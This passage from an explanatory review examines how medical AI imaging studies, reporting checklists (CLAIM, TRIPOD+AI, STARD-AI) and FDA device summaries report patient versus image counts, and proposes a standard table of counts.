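Among 209 Parkinson's studies that gave both accuracy and a participant count, Pinto Neto and Pinho found a weak tendency for accuracy to fall as the number of participants rose (rank correlation −0.22). The correlation was −0.39 for EEG studies and +0.18 for brain imaging studies. It was −0.38 for studies that used cross-validation and close to zero (−0.01) for those with a single held-out test set. An analysis that also included the type of data, the validation method and other factors explained only 13% of the variation in accuracy.

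In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds*, studies with 1,000 participants or fewer reported significantly better results than larger ones, with about twice the odds of detecting a case and about 60% lower odds of a false alarm. *Accuracy of Medical Image–Based Deep Learning for Detecting Microvascular Invasion*, a review of liver cancer, found no such advantage. Sensitivity was 79% in validation sets with fewer than 100 cases and 80% overall.

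Garcia-Atutxa, Villanueva-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for ovarian cancer diagnosis via ultrasound*, also found almost no relation between size and accuracy (rank correlation 0.08), but they measured size in images. Their interval for the correlation, −0.27 to 0.41, includes the value from the Parkinson's review. They left out the four studies with more than 5,000 images, one of which has 575,930 images, 90% of the total in their table. They conclude that sound methods matter more than dataset size, which may be true, but their data cannot show whether the number of patients matters.

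Image counts are a poor substitute for patient counts because they can make a small study look large. When ρ is high, a test on 800 slices from 20 people depends on luck almost as much as a test on one slice from each person. A lucky high score would then appear among the large studies, where it would hide any fall in accuracy with size. In the 11 pancreas studies with both counts, the order by number of images is almost unrelated to the order by number of patients (rank correlation about 0.1).

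Leaving out studies with no patient count can also bias the comparison. In the Parkinson's review, 43 studies were excluded because they reported an accuracy but no usable number of participants. If many of them split their data by image, they may have few participants and very high accuracy, and the true fall in accuracy with size would be steeper than −0.22. Checking this would require the missing counts. The gap in reporting can be larger in other fields. In *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Wireless Capsule Endoscopy*, 55 studies gave a number of samples, with a median of 17,640, but only 28 gave a number of patients, with a median of 174.

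Deeks' test, the usual statistical check for selective publication, has the same weakness. It tests for a relation between a study's accuracy and 1/√ESS. The effective sample size, ESS, is 4n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ is the number of cases with the disease and n₂ is the number without. This formula corrects for unequal groups but not for repeated images. A study of 25 sick and 25 healthy people has an ESS of 50. If each person has 40 images and the reviewer counts images, the ESS becomes 2,000 and the study moves from the small end of the plot to the large end.

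The knee reviewers ran this test on the AI results from in-house data and found a slope of 0.12, close to the zero expected without selective publication. But the 95% interval, from −6.18 to 6.44, is too wide to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction, and would be even if every study had counted the same thing.

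## What checklists and regulators require, and what is disclosed

Journals and regulators can ask for a missing patient count earlier than reviewers, who write to researchers after publication, when the records may be gone. Some journals recommend reporting checklists, which list the details a paper should include, and regulators see a manufacturer's evidence before a device goes on sale.

### Checklists for researchers

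*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) updates the 2020 checklist written for this field. Before the update, 72 physicians, AI scientists, editors and statisticians rated the original's contents. The new version has 44 items, and researchers mark each one yes, no or not applicable.

Item 35 covers the size of the dataset. Its heading is "Numbers of patients or examinations included and excluded", but its explanation also allows a count of images. A study that reports 10,000 images but no number of patients therefore satisfies the explanation but not the heading. Both require only one count. Item 2 requires the abstract to give the number of patients or examinations. Item 21 covers the size of the test set and how researchers chose that size, but it doesn't specify a unit. Item 36 covers the characteristics of the "cases" in each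 part of the data, and a case could be a patient or an image.

CLAIM has stronger requirements for reporting how data are split. Under item 20, researchers should state whether they divided the data by patient, by image or at some other level, and they should include this in the abstract. Tejani and colleagues advise keeping all of a patient's images in the same part of the split. They also discourage the ambiguous word "validation" and prefer "internal testing" and "external testing".

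*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist for studies of models that estimate the chance that a person has or will develop a condition. Gibson and colleagues used it to score the stroke and diabetes datasets of unknown origin. For each analysis, such as building, tuning and testing the model, researchers who follow the checklist report the number of participants and how many of them had the outcome (item 21). They also give these two numbers in the abstract. They justify the size of the study separately for development and testing (item 10). All the counts are of people, and no item mentions images.

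TRIPOD+AI is less specific about how researchers split the data. Item 12a covers whether they divided it, but not at which level, such as patient or image. The glossary defines test data as sharing no participants with the training data, so an image-level split that puts one person's images in both sets doesn't meet the definition. But researchers can complete every item without reporting the level of their split.

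*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adapts an older checklist for studies that measure how accurate a test is. It has 40 items, 14 of them new for AI and four revised, according to *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist*, a form from a study that follows the guideline. Under one revised item, researchers list the criteria for including participants separately from the criteria for including data. The items on size do not make this distinction. Item 15b covers "sample sizes" for training, validation and testing without naming a unit, and item 24 is a diagram of the flow of participants through the study. No item covers the unit of analysis or the level at which the data are split.

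Researchers can complete a reporting checklist without giving a number. One STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist, filled in for a study of software that analyses recorded sounds, has a column for where in the paper each detail appears. The researchers entered four paragraphs on model development for item 15b but left the entry for the intended sample size blank.

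| Checklist | Items on data size | Patients and images separately? | Unit of analysis? | Level of the split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM (2024) | 2, 21, 35, 36 | No, one count is enough | No item | Yes (items 2 and 20) |
| TRIPOD+AI | 10, 20a, 20b, 21 and the abstract | Patients only | No item, but every count is of participants | No item, but the glossary rules out shared participants |
| STARD-AI | 15b, 22, 24, 25 | Participants in the flow diagram, no unit for sample sizes | No item | No item |

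The three checklists have 111 items between them, but none requires both a patient count and an image count. For example, the CT study of oesophageal cancer reported testing its model on 3,133 slices from 50 patients, 25 of whom had cancer. Reporting only the 3,133 images would have satisfied the explanation of CLAIM's item 35, while TRIPOD+AI would have required only the number of participants and the number with cancer.

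A team that follows both CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI has to report the number of people in each part of the data and the level at which the data were split, such as patient or image. Readers need these two details most, so using both checklists would solve much of the problem, although reporting the number of images would still be optional.

The sample size items have another weakness. They encourage researchers to calculate in advance how much data they need, but don't mention repeated images. Suppose a team wants to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points. The usual formula is:

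n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

With p = 0.9 and a margin of 0.05, the required sample is 139 cases with the disease. A team with five images per patient could collect 140 images from only 28 patients. If the correlation between images of the same patient is ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 140 images are equivalent to about 47 independent ones and the margin is ±8.6 points. To reach ±5 points, the team would need 83 patients. It could still satisfy item 21 of CLAIM by reporting that its 140 images met a sample size calculation.

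Completing a checklist does not make a study sound. A team that splits its data by image and reports doing so has complied with item 20 of CLAIM, even though it ignored the item's accompanying advice. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for judging quality and direct readers to a separate one.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) makes 29 recommendations, some for dataset creators on documentation and the rest for dataset users. They come from the STANDING Together project, which drew on more than 350 people from 58 countries. The table above leaves out the recommendations because Alderman and colleagues intend them to prompt questions, not to serve as a checklist.

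Alderman and colleagues describe how a dataset's description can fail to show some people even when the total is correct. Curators may merge small groups into a category such as "other", or remove patients who do not fit the categories, for example those whose gender is neither male nor female. They also argue that every dataset has limitations, so readers should value a frank account of them and treat the lack of one as a limitation. By that standard, a missing patient count is a limitation of the dataset as well as a gap in the paper.

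### How often studies follow CLAIM

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combined earlier reviews in which readers had checked published studies against the 42-item 2020 version of CLAIM. Item-by-item results were available for 421 studies. The median study reported 26 items, and median compliance was 68% of applicable items.

The table shows the results for the items on data size and splits. Their numbers changed in the 2024 version.

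| Subject of the item | Number in 2020 | Number in 2024 | Result | Would a study that complies give a patient count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers divided the data | 20 | 19 | Reported by at least half | Not necessarily, since percentages are enough |
| Level of the split | 21 | 20 | Marked "not applicable" for at least half | No |
| Intended sample size | 19 | 21 | Reported by under half | Only if the unit is patients |
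| Flow of participants or cases | 33 | 35 | Reported by under half | Only if the unit is patients |
| Characteristics of the cases in each part | 34 | 36 | Reported by under half | Only if cases are patients and the paper gives numbers as well as percentages |

The reviewers counted partly reported items as reported, so full reporting is rarer than these results suggest. Measures of uncertainty, such as confidence intervals, were also among the 11 items that fewer than half of the studies reported. Many papers therefore lack both the number of patients and a margin of error, which would partly make up for the missing number.

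The result for the level of the split is odd, because any study that trains and tests a model on one collection has to divide the data at some level. Some of the 421 studies may only have tested finished software, so the item would not apply to them. But in the review of surgical-video studies, 58.0% split their data by patient and 29.8% by frame, so the item applied to at least 87.8% of the surgical-video studies. Some readers may have marked the item "not applicable" because the paper didn't discuss it, when they should have marked it missing.

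The readers' judgements are also uncertain. Of the 33 reviews in the main analysis, 28 used more than one reader, but only three of those measured how well the readers agreed. Critics of CLAIM often complained that deciding whether a paper had reported an item was subjective.

Reporting of data size seems to be improving. Later studies were more likely to report the intended sample size, the flow of participants and the level at which the data were split, although the correlations with year were weak to moderate. Among studies published after the checklist came out, reporting of the first two also improved, but overall compliance showed no significant trend. The checklist may have helped, but researchers were also becoming more aware of these problems for other reasons, and the review cannot separate the two effects.

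Compliance was higher in journals with more citations. The reviewers suggest that these journals may have stricter editors and peer reviewers. They also cite earlier research showing that imaging journals rarely require authors to use an AI checklist, and that CLAIM is the one these journals recommend most often.

### What device makers disclose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale and publishes summaries of the evidence. About 97% of AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require new clinical evidence for every device, so some summaries have no patient numbers because there was no study with patients.

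Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that AI devices, unlike drugs, have no predefined standards for reporting efficacy, safety and risks. In 2021 the FDA called for more transparency and better test data. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) report in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that current FDA guidance recommends prospective trials but does not require them, even for high-risk products. Neither paper describes a rule requiring manufacturers to publish the number of patients, as distinct from images, used in a test.

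Lin and colleagues read the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. Just over three quarters of the devices were for radiology.

| Detail in the public summary | Devices | Share of 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 368 | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 323 | 46.7% |
| Number of sites | 127 | 18.4% |
| Separate results for any group of patients | 60 | 8.7% |
| Demographic make-up | 31 | 4.5% |

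The abstract lists 385 devices with no reported sample size, but the results section gives 368, which matches the printed percentage (53.3%). The article also reports 368 devices with a study design and 323 without, the reverse of the sample-size counts in the results section, which may be a coincidence or a mix-up.

The median of the 323 sample sizes was 300, half were between 135 and 700, and the range was 5 to 374,160. Lin and colleagues describe these as numbers of participants, which suggests they counted people. But the article doesn't define "sample size", and the abstract calls it the training sample size, although the summaries mostly describe tests. The article also doesn't explain how the team recorded a summary that gave only a number of images or scans. If some of the sizes are image counts, the median number of patients is probably below 300.

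Even 300 patients are too few for many purposes. In the earlier tuberculosis software example, detecting a ten-point difference in sensitivity between men and women required 140 people of each sex with the disease. A test with 300 patients would be enough only if at least 280 of them had the disease, split about evenly between the sexes.

The 4.5% for demographic make-up may be too low. Lin and colleagues classified all 31 devices in that group by the share of patients from racial or ethnic minorities, so they may not have counted summaries that gave only patients' age and sex. This would also explain why more devices had results for separate groups (60) than had demographic information (31). Of the 60 devices, 49 had results by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity and one by skin tone.

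Separate results for groups of patients appeared in 19.3% of summaries for devices authorised from 2021 onwards, up from 2.5% before. When a summary gives no patient count, a reader can look for a journal article about the device, but the share of devices with an article fell from 43.7% to 31.9%. This may be partly because newer devices have had less time to appear in journals.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices listed by August 2024. The public documents described a clinical performance study for 505 of them (55.9%), stated that there had been no such study for 218, and did not address the question for 180. So at least 24% of the devices had no clinical study, which probably explains some of the missing sample sizes in Lin and colleagues' data.

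Where there was a study, the documents often left out basic details, and about half (51.3%) did not give the study design. Information was broken down by sex for 28.7% of the studies and by age group for 23.2%. Windecker and colleagues also recorded sample sizes, but their article does not summarise them. They note that Europe has no public list devoted to authorised AI devices, so this kind of count would be hard to make there.

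Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered clinical trials of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 5, 2025, and found one for only 34. All of these trials have a sample size on record, but fewer than half of the summaries that Lin and colleagues read give one. Nine trials had fewer than 100 participants, 16 had between 100 and 500, and nine had more than 500.

The difference probably arises because ClinicalTrials.gov, where the trials were registered, has a field for the number of people enrolled, while manufacturers write the FDA summaries largely in their own way. Companies that register a trial may also be more open in general. The registry helps few readers of imaging research, because only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

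### Labels and cards for datasets

Researchers who reuse a dataset depend on what its creators wrote down, so some groups have designed standard descriptions to accompany the data. One is the Dataset Nutrition Label, a web page modelled on food labels. In *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label*, Li, Taylor and colleagues (2025) made one for SLICE-3D, a collection of more than 400,000 skin lesion images from seven dermatology centres.

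To make the label, they answered about 60 questions on ownership, collection methods, ethical review, suitable uses and known risks. Two dermatologists then checked the draft. The label marks each risk green for safe, yellow for risky or grey for unknown. The limitations it lists include a lack of skin tone data, far more harmless lesions than cancers, and the absence of some rare cancers.

The article describes SLICE-3D by its images and centres but does not give the number of patients. Each image is a crop from a 3D photograph of a person's whole body, so a single session can yield many images, and the number of patients could be a tiny fraction of the 400,000 images. More than 13,000 people entered a competition based on these images, and anyone reading about it would see the image count first.

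Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of a dataset label depends on the information used to make it. Making a label takes expert time, two teams might describe the same dataset differently, and there is little research on whether labels change which datasets developers choose.

RSNA runs a similar library for radiology, called ATLAS. RSNA (2026) announced that it had more than 230 cards describing models and datasets in 31 subspecialties. The announcement does not list the "key attributes" that each card covers. A shared card format makes datasets easier to compare only if it has separate fields for patients and images.

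*New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable* (Yesil, 2026) reports on TRAM-AI, a checklist that a panel of 33 experts published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in October 2026. It has 14 items for checking whether developers can use the files in a public dataset. An item stayed on the list only if at least 75% of the panel agreed that it was both critical and feasible.

The panel's researchers tried the checklist on ten public datasets. Nine had subject-level mapping, presumably a record of which images belong to which person. Only three had a standard partition key, a file that assigns cases to the training or test set. One had an automatic way to check that the downloaded files were complete and undamaged.

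If a dataset maps each image to a patient, anyone can count the patients, even if the documentation never gives the total. Developers can also use the mapping to make a sound patient-level split, so Yesil goes too far in arguing that they cannot reliably separate training data from test data without partition keys. The main problem with missing keys is that two teams will probably split the data differently, so their scores are not directly comparable.

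Nine out of ten is far higher than the 16% of fundus photograph listings that gave a patient count, but the two figures measure different things. The pilot datasets may have been well-known collections with careful curators, and ten are too few to estimate the rate among the thousands available.

### Reasons for leaving counts out

Hospitals have good reason to protect privacy by removing the link between a patient's images, since several images of one person may reveal more than a single image. Full anonymity also allowed HyperKvasir to be published without patients' consent. But the total number of patients identifies nobody, and a hospital can count them before it deletes the link. Curators can also keep the link and replace names with arbitrary codes, as CT-RATE did. In the TRAM-AI pilot, nine of the ten datasets met the standard for de-identification and nine had subject-level mapping,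 so at least eight satisfied both criteria.

**Lost identifiers.** Old teaching atlases, pictures from websites and copies on Kaggle lack patient counts because identifiers were lost, not because of privacy rules. Nobody may be able to recover these counts, and requiring them would exclude some useful data. Collins and colleagues advise researchers to state plainly when they do not know something on the checklist. Researchers can often give an upper limit as well. For example, the 117 capsule videos in Kvasir-Capsule come from at most 117 patients, which shows that the 4.7 million frames come from a small group of people.

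Manufacturers may want to keep the size and sources of their training data secret from competitors. This concern is reasonable for training data but weak for test data, because the number of patients in a test reveals little about how the software works. The summaries for 323 devices did give a sample size, so many companies are willing to publish one.

Journals limit the length of papers, and the CLAIM checklist already has 44 items. Both CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI allow researchers to move details to a supplement. Patient numbers belong in the main paper, though, because reviewers compiling study sizes may not open the supplement. They also take up little space, and TRIPOD+AI lists them even among the items for the abstract.

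### A minimum table of counts

Most of the problems in comparing studies would disappear if every paper included one small table. The example below uses made-up numbers for an invented study of software that detects a lung disease on chest X-rays.

| | Training | Tuning | Internal test | External test | Total, each person counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Patients | 2,400 | 300 | 300 | 400 | 3,400 |
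| Patients from the largest hospital | 2,100 | 262 | 263 | 400 | 2,625 |
| Patients with the disease | 480 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 700 |
| Women with the disease | 212 | 26 | 27 | 45 | 310 |
| Examinations | 3,120 | 390 | 384 | 460 | 4,354 |
| Images, without augmented copies | 5,760 | 720 | 708 | 840 | 8,028 |
| Images per patient, median (most) | 2 (38) | 2 (21) | 2 (19) | 2 (9) | 2 (38) |

Three sentences under the table would complete it. In this example, they could be: "The unit of analysis is the patient, and each patient's score is the highest score among their images. We split the data by patient, using medical record numbers. We calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole patients."

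The last column shows whether the groups overlap. The four groups add up to 3,400 patients, which is also the number of different people, so nobody is in two groups. If there were only 3,250 different people, some would be in more than one group, and a reader would know to ask whether any had been in both training and testing.

The row for patients with the disease shows how precisely the test can measure sensitivity. The study's headline figure might be 8,028 images, but its sensitivity on the internal test is based on only 60 people. If the software detects the disease in 54 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 95%. Only 27 of the 60 are women, so a separate estimate for women would be very uncertain.

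The rows on hospitals help readers judge diversity. The two training hospitals supply 87.5% and 12.5% of the training patients, so the effective number of hospitals is 1.3. The test at the third hospital is therefore the best evidence of how the software would perform at other hospitals.

The median and maximum number of images per patient show whether a few patients account for a large share of the images, in which case the design effect is likely to be large.

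Other fields would need different rows. A pathology study would give slides and distinct tiles in place of images, and would separately report the number of draws made in training. A CT study would give scans, reconstructed volumes and slices. The rows for patients should stay the same in every field because they make studies comparable. Researchers who do not know a number can write "unknown" or an upper bound such as "at most 117".

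Researchers already have most of this information. Any team that splits its data by patient has to know which data came from which patient. TRIPOD+AI already covers the number of patients and the number with the disease. Item 35 of CLAIM accepts the number of patients, examinations or images, so changing "or" to "and" would cover all three. None of the three checklists has an item on the number of images per patient.

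The same table would fit in a device summary. A manufacturer that considers its training data confidential could leave out the training and tuning columns and still show how many people were in its tests.
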